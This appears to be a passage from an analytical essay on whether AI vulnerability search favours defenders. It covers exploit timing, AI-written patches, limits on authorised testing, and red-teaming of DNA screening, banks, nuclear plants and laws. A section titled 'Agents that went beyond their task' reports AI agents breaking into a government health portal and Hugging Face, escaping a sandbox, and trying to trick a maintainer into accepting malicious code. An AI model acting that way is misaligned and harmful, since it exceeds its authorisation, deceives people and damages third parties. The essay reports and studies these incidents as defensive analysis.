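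Practice has started to change anyway. Coopersmith told the list that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and three widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to agree with Stanley.

### How quickly attackers and defenders act

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they discover. However, published estimates of the time to exploitation differ by months.

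The most alarming figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant’s Data Proves It* reports that Mandiant's M-Trends 2026 puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning attackers struck a week before the patch on average. The mean can be negative even if most attacks came after the patch. If attackers used one flaw 60 days before its patch and two others 19 and 20 days after theirs, the mean would be minus seven, although prompt patching would have stopped two of the three attacks. Mandiant's figure comes from breaches it investigated in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, so it doesn't measure the effect of that generation of models.

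VulnCheck's average time to exploitation is 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). VulnCheck counts from when a flaw gets a public CVE record, an entry in the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation*, a summary of press coverage, gives about eight hours from disclosure to exploitation in 2026, down from 53 days in 2024. These figures can't all describe the same set of flaws. Including old flaws that attackers have only just started using also changes an average a great deal, and none of these averages includes flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. The direction of the figures is therefore more useful than their size, and both VulnCheck's and ThreatCluster's suggest that attacks are getting faster.

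Repair seems to be getting slower. ThreatCluster reports that in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, the median time to fix a known exploited flaw rose to 43 days, and the share of organisations that fully patched such flaws fell from 38% to 26%. Organisations have most reason to fix these flaws. If the 43-day median also held for other flaws, at least half the fixes would still be missing when Anthropic's 30-day wait ended. The low share of full patching may overstate the danger, because an organisation that patches its public servers but misses one internal machine presumably doesn't count as fully patched.

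VulnCheck's figures on AI-found flaws are more reassuring. The company identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help in the first half of 2026, and knew of attacks using 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. In a later count of Anthropic's findings, it knew of attacks using 2 of 442.

Patrick Garrity, who wrote both VulnCheck analyses, concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. That's fair for the flaws he counted, but he counted only published flaws whose finders credited AI. This excludes zero-days that attackers found with AI and kept secret, which matter most for the symmetric-access argument. The count also misses attacks that nobody detected. The exploitation rate could also be low because defenders patched the flaws before attackers got to them. The largest programmes began only in April and May,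 so many of the flaws they found were still private when the count ended.

### Patches written by AI

If AI could repair flaws as fast as it finds them, the backlog would disappear. Claude Security and similar tools already draft patches for their users. Anthropic also includes a candidate patch in its reports on open-source software when it can, and labels the patch as AI-generated.

AI systems' measured success at fixing bugs has improved quickly. In January 2024 Google reported that one of its Gemini models had fixed 15% of a set of fairly simple bugs. In August 2025, at the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs, and patched 43 of them. The tests were different, so the two results don't give a precise rate of progress. Current models are much stronger than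 those used in either test.

A patch that passes its tests can still be wrong. GenProg, a program that predates language models, repaired code by trying random edits until the tests passed. It had apparently fixed 55 of 105 bugs, but when Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined its patches in 2015, they found correct patches for only two. Many of the others removed functions that the tests didn't check. Language models can analyze code far better than GenProg could, but they can still produce patches like these if the only requirement is that an exploit stops working. In the gym's case, deleting the form would stop the attack on members' accounts but also prevent members from changing their addresses.

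A good test of the gym's patch would therefore check that a member can still change her own address but not a stranger's, either through this form or through the gym's phone app, which may use different code. It would also check that front-desk staff keep any access they are supposed to have. A model can write all of these tests once somebody has told it the rules, but it may otherwise omit the one for front-desk staff.

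Even a patch that correctly fixes a flaw can break something else, and the risk grows with the number of patches. If one patch in 200 breaks something for customers, a supplier that ships 20 a week will cause a problem about every ten weeks. At 100 a week it will cause one every fortnight, and some customers will start to delay their updates, with good reason. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although no AI was involved.

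AI-written patches help most when the software's owner can test them thoroughly, install them on a few machines first and reverse them quickly. Cloud companies can usually do this with their own services. A volunteer maintainer can save some programming time by accepting a draft patch from Anthropic, but still has to review it and is responsible if it breaks other people's software.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects developers eventually to build AI search into the way they write code, which should make new code much harder to exploit. He calls the period before that a "critical window of risk", because defenders still have to harden all the software already in use.

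### Flaws that need a replacement

Some of that software will never get a patch. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The developers have fixed the library, but a device with a built-in copy stays vulnerable until its manufacturer produces an update and the owner installs it. The manufacturer may have dropped the product or gone out of business.

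In April 2024, researchers reported a serious flaw in several old D-Link storage devices, about 92,000 of which were reachable from the internet. D-Link had already ended support and told owners to replace them. Even if a defender's AI search had found the flaw first, there would have been no patch to install. The owner of such a device can only disconnect it, restrict who can reach it or buy a new one.

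Cryptography can have the same problem without any mistake in the code. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can forge the owner's signature. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit keys within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many keys together. If factoring keys together takes less work per key, it becomes worthwhile to attack keys that nobody would have bothered with individually.

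The lasting remedy is to stop using these keys. NIST, the US standards agency, stopped accepting 1024-bit RSA for government signatures at the end of 2013, so defenders have had plenty of warning. A website can switch to a longer key in minutes. But if a device checks its software updates against a 1024-bit key stored permanently in one of its chips, the manufacturer can't replace that key by sending out a new one. An attacker who factors the key can sign a malicious update that the device will accept as genuine.

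## Limits placed on the defender's own search

Contrary to premise 5, defenders are rarely allowed to look everywhere an attacker can, because they face legal and operational limits that attackers ignore. In the United States and Britain, it is a crime to break into a computer without authorisation, and an organisation can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. Most organisations also keep testers away from some of their own systems, because testing could break them.

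### What an authorised test leaves out

A red team and its client first agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the team may attack, which methods it may use and when it must ask for approval. Secure Cyber Defense's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Penetration Testing* restricts tests to systems listed in the contract and leaves out live systems whose failure could disrupt the business. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* instead includes everything except what clients ask to leave out. Praetorian bans denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding. Its testers need the client's approval to create accounts, change passwords or impersonate a customer, and it asks clients to reply within two business days.

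Most exclusions fall into four groups.

| Left out | Reason | What the search may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live systems that might fail | An outage could harm customers or patients | Settings that differ from those on the test copy |
| Suppliers | Only the supplier can give permission | A supplier's login to the organisation's network |
| Staff | Deceiving employees can upset them and damage trust | A help desk that resets passwords for strangers |
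| Destructive actions | Some damage is permanent | Backups that don't work |

Suppliers sometimes agree to take part. California CND's *Security Assessment*, a state guide to testing, includes a template letter for asking a supplier to approve an upcoming test.

Suppose the firm behind the gym's software pays a support company to log in to the three hundred gyms' systems and fix problems remotely. The firm searches its own software but has no permission to search the support company's systems. An attacker has five routes through the software, each with a 20% chance of working, and one through the support company, with a 15% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 72%.

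The firm's search closes all five software routes, and the attacker's chance falls to 15%. This is a large improvement, but the support company, previously the attacker's worst route, is now the best one. A thousand more runs on the software would leave the chance at 15%, because no run can find a flaw in an area excluded from the search.

Defense One (2025) quotes a US National Security Agency (NSA) official as saying that no target is too small for state hackers, because they have the resources to scan and exploit systems en masse. She often hears small defence suppliers say they are too small to interest anyone, and the support company may think the same.

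### The search system and its findings as targets

Defenders also limit their searches because a system that finds and confirms flaws can be used to attack. An exploit that proves a flaw on a test copy will often work on the live system. *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), an assessment by Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that people can misuse the same models to develop malware.

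It can be hard to tell from the work itself whether a model is being used for attack or defense. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) discusses the export controls that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. By Anthropic's account, the government acted over a bypass in which the model essentially read a codebase and fixed its flaws, and a defender would ask for the same work.

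Riegler and colleagues also tested how much of a search system's ability comes from the model. They ran a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) on a program with nine planted weaknesses. With a full harness, which included hand-written detection rules and a collection of exploits, the system found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model couldn't confirm any of them by crashing the program, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. The experiment covers only one program, but it suggests that a defender should guard its harness as carefully as its access to the model, because a thief who already has an open-weight model might gain a lot from a good one.

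The list of open findings may be even more valuable. On 22 May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Another 455 had been reported but had no known patch. Anyone who stole the list would have had nearly 1,300 serious flaws, many already checked by experts, without running a search.

If an attacker steals a defender's list of unrepaired flaws, the defender can end up worse off than if it had never searched. Suppose the gym's supplier has 300 flaws on its list, and the attacker's own model could find ten of them. The theft gives the attacker 290 flaws it would otherwise have missed. The danger grows with the number of unrepaired flaws, so a defender that can't repair quickly may do better to search in smaller batches.

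The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to consider the security, legal, operational and staffing risks before they start, and whether AI is the best way to achieve what they want, according to Digital Watch's summary, *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

### The usual safeguards and what they cost

The usual safeguards are to search a test copy, give the agent few permissions, cap its spending, have a person approve risky steps and keep the findings only briefly. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a search of AISI's own research platform that used several of these. Over two weeks, AISI staff searched a separate copy of the platform with no real data or ordinary users. They assumed an attacker who already had a researcher's level of access.

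They tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent only read the source code. It produced the most reports of high or critical flaws, but many were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Although this method was the easiest to set up, it took the most human effort because experienced engineers had to spend so much time sorting the reports. In the second, an agent explored the test copy by itself. In the third, a security researcher worked with the model and approved every action before it ran.

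The second and third methods both found a configuration mistake that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. The third method found it despite requiring human approval. This is only one case, but it's encouraging for defenders who worry that close supervision makes a search useless.

Approval can still take a lot of time. AISI's researcher was working alongside the model and could answer at once. If an agent has to request approval 20 times in a row, and the client takes two business days each time, the requests will add eight working weeks to the test. An organisation can avoid most of this delay by having somebody on duty during the test, or by approving low-risk steps in advance.

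Searching a test copy reduces coverage only slightly if the copy closely matches the live system. AISI's copy did, so the findings applied to both. An organisation whose test copy is a year out of date may miss recent changes to the live system and waste time on flaws that no longer exist there.

Spending caps limit the number of runs, and a defender may need many times as many runs as an attacker. But AISI's whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, and one model found the five-step attack for under £150. Most organisations could afford several such searches, though AISI thinks it might have found more with a larger budget.

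The UK government restricted a larger pilot to code that was already public. This code had passed a review before publication, so teams could send it to AI companies with little further checking. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine government organisations in a month, for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding. One of the flaws would have let a stranger run code on a machine used to build an important government service. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses. The centre plans to extend the search to private code in a second phase. Until then, the programme can't search private code, though an attacker who has stolen some of it can.

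If a defender keeps findings only briefly, a thief has less to steal. But a defender who deletes everything can't compare later runs with earlier ones to estimate how many flaws remain, or check whether an old flaw has returned. A reasonable compromise is to delete the working exploit once the patch is in place, and keep a short description of the flaw and the test that detects it.

### Agents that went beyond their task

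Some AI agents have attacked systems without authorisation. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for data on Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The agent's task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on messages the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. This internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the breach happened during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, as Compton reports in *Australian prime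 minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026).

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, but it didn't email the agency responsible until 10 September. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Exploiting the flaw required no account or password, so other attackers could have used it during that time if they had found it.

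The other major cases began as security tests. In July, an agent escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). Hugging Face used its own AI to help detect and investigate the attack.

Later that month, AISI ran a test in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden flag. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI shut the tests down within an hour of the first alert and has found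 no resulting harm.

These figures don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. The agents had instructions about which networks they could attack but, according to OpenAI (2026), none about how they could use the internet. Some also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains their behaviour, because agents also went beyond the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The agents also may not always have understood that they were acting in the real world.

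OpenAI describes a simpler failure in a test by the security company Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, so a model broke into a real website, apparently taking it for part of the test.

Some of AISI's agents went outside their task even though it had a clear end point, which gives an agent less reason to seek extra access than an open-ended goal does. Defenders therefore need to set and test limits that work even when an agent doesn't follow its instructions. AISI had been relying on general security monitoring, which detected its agents' activity only afterwards. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can stop an agent during a run.

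If an AI agent breaks into a supplier's system during a test, the organisation that ran the test may be responsible for the damage. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to narrow the next test by excluding suppliers' systems, and an attacker may then have the best chance of getting in through those systems.

### Whether the limits leave attackers an edge

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the Defense Department probably knew of only a small share of the vulnerabilities in its weapon systems because its testing was limited. The report predates AI search, which makes testing much cheaper but doesn't expand where testers are permitted to look.

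AISI's incident gives a rough idea of what an agent might do without such limits. When the simulated network proved hard to break into, one agent targeted an open-source project and its maintainers. Most authorised tests would have put both off limits. But none of the serious attempts worked, so the incident is better evidence that attackers will try these routes than that they will succeed.

The best reply is that many defenders, each searching only the systems it is allowed to search, can together cover systems that no single defender is allowed to search in full. The support company can search its own systems, which the gym's supplier isn't allowed to do. If the support company has an 80% chance of closing the remaining route, the attacker's chance of success falls from 15% to 3%.

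Separate searches work especially well against attacks that need several steps. Suppose an attack needs one flaw in the gym's software and another in the payment company's. Either company can stop it by repairing its own flaw, even without knowing about the other. If each has an independent 70% chance of doing so, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them stops the attack.

Searches limited to one company's own system work less well when the mistake is in how two systems interact. Suppose a supplier assumes that its payment company checks whether a refund is going back to the card that paid, while the payment company assumes that the supplier has already checked. Each system does what its owner intended, so separate searches may both report nothing even though an attacker can send refunds to any card. To find this kind of mistake reliably, the companies have to test the systems together,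 or at least tell each other their assumptions.

The United States has run something close to many bounded searches with its defence suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* describes an NSA programme, launched in 2024, that gives small defence contractors free automated penetration tests using Horizon3.ai's NodeZero. SC Media's *Free NSA cyber services program expands* reports that the programme grew from 200 organisations to 1,000 in 2025. The tests had found 50,000 vulnerabilities in 20,000 hours, and contractors had dealt with 70% of them. More than 70% of those repairs were significantly faster than the industry standard.

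An arms manufacturer usually can't test its small suppliers' networks by attacking them, but suppliers that join the NSA's programme agree to be tested. The programme's tool searches from inside a contractor's network and shows how an intruder could move through it, according to an agency official whose webinar remarks MeriTalk reported. The DOD Cyber Crime Center's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026) describes a second programme, which looks for flaws from outside, in public websites and other online systems that contractors volunteer.

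The NSA's results show that bounded searches can work on a large scale, and that even small companies can repair most of the flaws found. But contractors had not yet dealt with 15,000 of the 50,000 flaws (30%). The figures also count only what the tests found, so they don't show how many more flaws an attacker with no limits would find.

On the evidence so far, limits on how defenders search seem to hinder them much less than limits on where they search. AISI's staff found a five-step attack while approving every action. A defender can often make up for slow or cautious runs by doing more of them, but not for lacking permission to test a supplier. An organisation could measure the effect of limits on where it searches by checking, after each real intrusion, whether the attacker's route went through anything its rules had excluded. If many routes did, the organisation would probably gain more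 from persuading its suppliers to be tested than from another thousand runs on its own code.

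## Searching institutions for weaknesses

Attackers can also get in through an organisation's rules and staff, which are harder to search than its software. The gym's front desk, for example, might change a member's e-mail address for any caller who gives the member's date of birth. This is much the same flaw as the one in the web form, but the gym can't run a thousand agents against a copy of its front desk, as it can with its software. The manager could ask a friend to phone the desk and try it. She could then bring in a stricter rule, but it would work only if every receptionist remembered it.

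A defender who wants to search an institution for weaknesses needs the institution itself or a copy of it to attack, and a way to tell whether an attack has worked. Someone with the right authority then has to fix any weaknesses by changing the institution's rules, its equipment or how its staff work.

| Target | What the searcher attacks | Sign of success | Patch | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
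| DNA screening | The screening software | A dangerous order passes | A software update | The firms that make the software |
| A bank | Its live systems and staff | Access to an important service or its data | New settings, procedures or training | The bank, overseen by regulators |
| A nuclear plant | The site, in a mock assault | Simulated damage to enough safety equipment | A better defence plan or more guards | The plant's owner |
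| A law | Its text | Lawyers, or eventually a court, agree that the loophole works | An amendment | The legislature |

### DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for genes for dangerous toxins or from dangerous viruses. Most of this software looks for sequences similar to known dangerous ones. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to investigate whether AI tools for designing proteins could produce versions of a toxin that the software would miss. The Tech (2025) reports that they worked with the biochemist David Baker on altered sequences for the poison ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all of them passed the screening.

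Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues published a much larger test in the journal *Science* in October 2025. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that it used about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. The screening tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the altered versions. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that detection rates for ricin variants fell to zero in some cases. After an update by their makers, the tools caught about 97% of the altered versions.

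The repair took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, and DNA companies around the world received the update. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the researchers took their procedure from the emergency response teams that handle software zero-days. The researchers worked with a small group of screening firms and DNA companies, and told few others until they had a fix.

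Ten months is fast for an institution, but it is longer than the six or seven months that open-weight models need to catch up with restricted ones. The defenders didn't have even that head start, because the protein-design tools were open source and anyone could have run the same search. They may have had time because hardly anyone was attacking. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience says the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thinks the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA may be close to zero. The low number of referrals is weaker evidence about skilled attackers, because an order that fooled the software would probably not have led to a referral.

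A design that passes the screening is useless as a weapon if the protein doesn't work, and the test didn't check this because the researchers made none of the proteins. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told the same programme that laboratory tests would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* by using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They found that the design tools couldn't yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and evaded screening. The 3% that still passed therefore probably overstates the remaining danger.

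In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the updated tools on shorter stretches of DNA. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. On the short stretches that tools were supposed to handle by October 2026 under US guidance, the four tools still scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The sample included only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, so the results are good evidence that the tools keep catching what they could catch before, but not that they have closed the remaining gap.

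All of these tools may also eventually miss the same proteins. Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by similarity to fail if a future design tool could make working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Replacements that predict what a sequence does are still at an early stage, and none is ready to use.

The update also did nothing to fix weaknesses in how people and companies handle orders, because better sequence matching doesn't verify that a customer exists. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which 36 of 38 DNA providers shipped material from the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory, including 12 of the 13 providers that belonged to the industry's main consortium.

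Khan and Thorat (2026) discuss what seems to be the same test in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*. They note that the consortium replied that its system had worked as intended, so the two sides didn't agree that there was a flaw to repair. Screening is also largely voluntary, and Khan and Thorat warn that a buyer can turn to a company in a country with weaker enforcement. Even if 95% of companies install an update, an attacker who adapts can still order from the other 5%.

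### Banks

British regulators have tested banks with simulated attacks since 2014, in a programme called CBEST. Threat intelligence specialists first work out who might plausibly attack a particular bank, such as state hackers, organised criminals or a disloyal employee, and how they might do it. Accredited testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses they find. The tests can include deceiving staff, which many ordinary penetration tests leave out.

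The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 of these tests, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Most of the weaknesses it describes could be found without a powerful AI. Testers got in through unpatched or badly configured computers and weak passwords. They also found passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, and found accounts that had more access than their owners needed. Some networks had too few internal barriers, and some monitoring systems didn't detect the testers. Several help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

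American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes regulators saying that their findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses", and picks out patching and identity controls. The recurring gaps suggest that banks learn slowly from published accounts of other banks' failures. They don't prove that any one bank failed to fix the weaknesses found in its own test, because each report covers only the institutions tested in that cycle.

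The Bank of England explains that quick fixes often leave the cause in place. A bank can delete a spreadsheet of passwords in a minute, but if its staff have 40 passwords to remember and no better place to keep them, somebody will soon make another spreadsheet. Deleting the spreadsheet is like blocking one exploit without fixing the flaw it uses. The regulators therefore want banks to check that a repair has reduced the risk.

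Repairs that depend on people are also less reliable than repairs to code. The patched web form checks the member number every time. Suppose a bank tells its help desk to call employees back on a known number before resetting a password, and staff do so on 98% of calls. An attacker who can make 100 calls has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one reset without the check. The criminal group Scattered Spider has persuaded help desks to reset both passwords and the second step of a login. The bank can reduce this risk by having staff report suspicious calls, so that it can stop an attacker after fewer attempts.

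The regulators also strongly encourage banks to change testing firms from one CBEST assessment to the next, and look more closely at banks that don't. A new firm may try routes that the last one neglected, which is also the reason to mix AI models.

### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at nuclear power plants with mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force exercises. An opposing team tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to seriously damage the reactor core, while the guards carry out their defence plan. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) compares the exercises to a sophisticated version of laser tag. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has long campaigned for stricter security at the plants.

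The opposing team has a specified strength, known as the design basis threat. The public version of the rule, in the eCFR (the online code of US federal regulations), includes armed assault, insiders, vehicle bombs on land or water, and cyber attack. The NRC keeps the details in non-public documents, according to its *Design Basis Threat* (2005). This secrecy helps the defence because an attacker who knew exactly how many people the guards had prepared for could bring more.

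The biggest omission is attack from the air. Lyman writes that the NRC never required plants to defend against jets or drones, even after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) notes that a 2009 rule did require procedures for responding to aircraft threats, but a plant can have such procedures without being able to stop an aircraft. An adaptive attacker has reason to look at what the specification omits. According to Lyman, al Qaeda considered hitting a nuclear plant on 11 September and decided against it partly because it wrongly thought the airspace was protected.

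The gap results from how the NRC sets the specification. A 2006 NRC voting record describes the threat as the one that private guards "should reasonably" have to defend against. This divides responsibility sensibly between a company and the state, but it bases the test on what a company can fairly be asked to do, and a real attacker may be stronger than the one specified. A plant can therefore pass every exercise while premise 1 of the symmetric-access argument is false.

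Most plants now pass their mock-attack exercises. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* records 33 exercises in 18 inspections in 2025, one of them at a nuclear fuel facility. The NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. By 1998, in an earlier version of the programme, mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman puts the failure rate since 2005 at about 5% to 10% of plants a year. The rates aren't strictly comparable because the exercises and the assumed attacker both changed between the two periods, but he accepts that security improved significantly.

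However, each plant gets very few exercises. If a plant's guards would lose to one in ten of the attacks that the specification allows, they would still win both of two exercises 81% of the time. An inspector would need 29 exercises to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which would take more than 40 years at two exercises every three years. Simulations like those in Drexler's design competition could try thousands of attacks, but they would miss a gate that the guards habitually leave open unless somebody had included that habit in the model.

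In institutions, even the search for weaknesses needs agreement. The NRC shut down the earlier programme in 1998 after pressure from the industry, then reinstated it when staff took their objections to the press. In 2005 Congress required the NRC by law to run exercises. Lyman reports that the commissioners decided in April 2026 to replace these by 2028 with exercises that plants run themselves while the NRC observes. In its report to Congress, the NRC says its wider changes to inspections are meant to remove redundancy and reduce unnecessary regulatory burden.

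The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) quotes Lyman comparing the new exercises to professional wrestling, because plant managers will stage both sides. His point about incentives is strong. A software company that searches its own code badly may suffer when an attacker finds the flaw, but attacks on nuclear plants are so rare that an owner could run easy exercises for decades without anyone noticing.

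### Laws

A statute is much easier to copy than a bank or a power plant because it is text, which a model can read any number of times. In December 2022 Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed an AI tool called Shelter Check in the journal *Tax Notes Federal*. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) explains that the tool is meant to let Congress, the courts, academics and the US tax authority find ways of minimising tax before accountants and lawyers do. Congress could run such a tool on a bill before passing it, much as a developer searches new code for vulnerabilities before release.

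*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tested the idea on schemes that taxpayers had used. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 had to judge whether a scheme worked, including versions with an added step that should have defeated it. They also had to fill in a missing step, and to devise a whole scheme from the taxpayer's background and goals and the relevant law. No model consistently produced workable schemes, but an older model, o1-preview, produced one that appears to be entirely new and to work.

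The researchers posted that scheme online, where Congress and tax advisers could read it on the same day. Unlike a software developer, a legislature can't fix a flaw in private, because it has to debate the change in public.

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) presents a prototype that works on tax rules people have translated into a formal language. A computer can run many scenarios through the translated rules, which makes them the closest equivalent in law to a test copy of a software system. The translation can introduce mistakes, though, and the prototype will miss any loophole that depends on an untranslated rule.

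Some legal flaws do damage even when no one is trying to save tax. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) defines a legal zero-day as an undiscovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as it is discovered, without a lawsuit, and takes weeks or months to correct. The discovery must also come from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new law doesn't count. The paper's main example is section 44(i) of the Australian constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that several members were citizens of other countries, some without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the crisis lasted about 18 months.

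To test whether AI could find such flaws, Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers plant them in real legislation. In one case, a lawyer slightly narrowed some definitions. They still read naturally, but the law no longer covered some conduct it should have made illegal. Each test case took an expert three to ten hours to make. The models received the original and altered texts, shortened to the relevant sections, and had to explain the flaw. A second AI compared each answer with the lawyer's.

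| Model | Puzzles solved | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.00% | ± 13.50 |
| o3 | 6.67% | ± 9.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.19% | ± 5.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.33% | ± 3.50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.22% | ± 3.35 |
| o4-mini | 1.85% | ± 2.78 |

The error margins are too wide to rank the models. The percentages are consistent with a set of only nine puzzles, with the best model succeeding in nine of 90 attempts. If those attempts had been independent, its margin would have been about 6 points. The reported margin is wider, so the successes were probably concentrated in a few puzzles. If so, running the model again would help less than a 10% success rate suggests, because it might never solve some of the other puzzles.

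All six models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. The task was easier than a real search because the models had the original text for comparison and only the relevant sections to read. But it was also harder because each puzzle had a single correct answer, while a real body of law may contain many flaws and an attacker can use any of them.

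Even a perfect reading of the constitution would have revealed only part of the Australian problem. The text of section 44(i) had been public for more than a century, but people lacked facts about particular politicians' parents and birthplaces, and about other countries' citizenship laws. Similarly, whether a tax scheme works can depend on a taxpayer's circumstances, which an adviser knows but the people drafting the law have to imagine.

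It can also be hard to say what counts as a legal flaw. The gym's owner would call the faulty form a mistake, but one member of a legislature may regard a tax exemption as a loophole while another voted for the bill because of it.

### How coverage and overlap compare with software

Searchers can run far more tests on text or a program than on a working organisation. The DNA study tried about 76,000 designs, while the CBEST report covers 13 tests and a nuclear plant undergoes about two mock attacks every three years. Running many tests doesn't guarantee high coverage. The DNA study's designs all came from 72 known proteins, and Casadevall asked afterwards, "what vulnerabilities don't we know about that will require future corrections?"

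None of these studies measured how much their findings overlap with what real attackers would find. The overlap is probably highest in DNA screening, where attackers could use the same open-source design tools, although they couldn't necessarily test their designs against a company's private software. It could also be fairly high for laws, because both sides can give the same public text to the same models. CBEST tries to increase overlap by imitating the attackers that each bank is most likely to face. The exercises at nuclear plants have no overlap with attacks that the specification leaves out.

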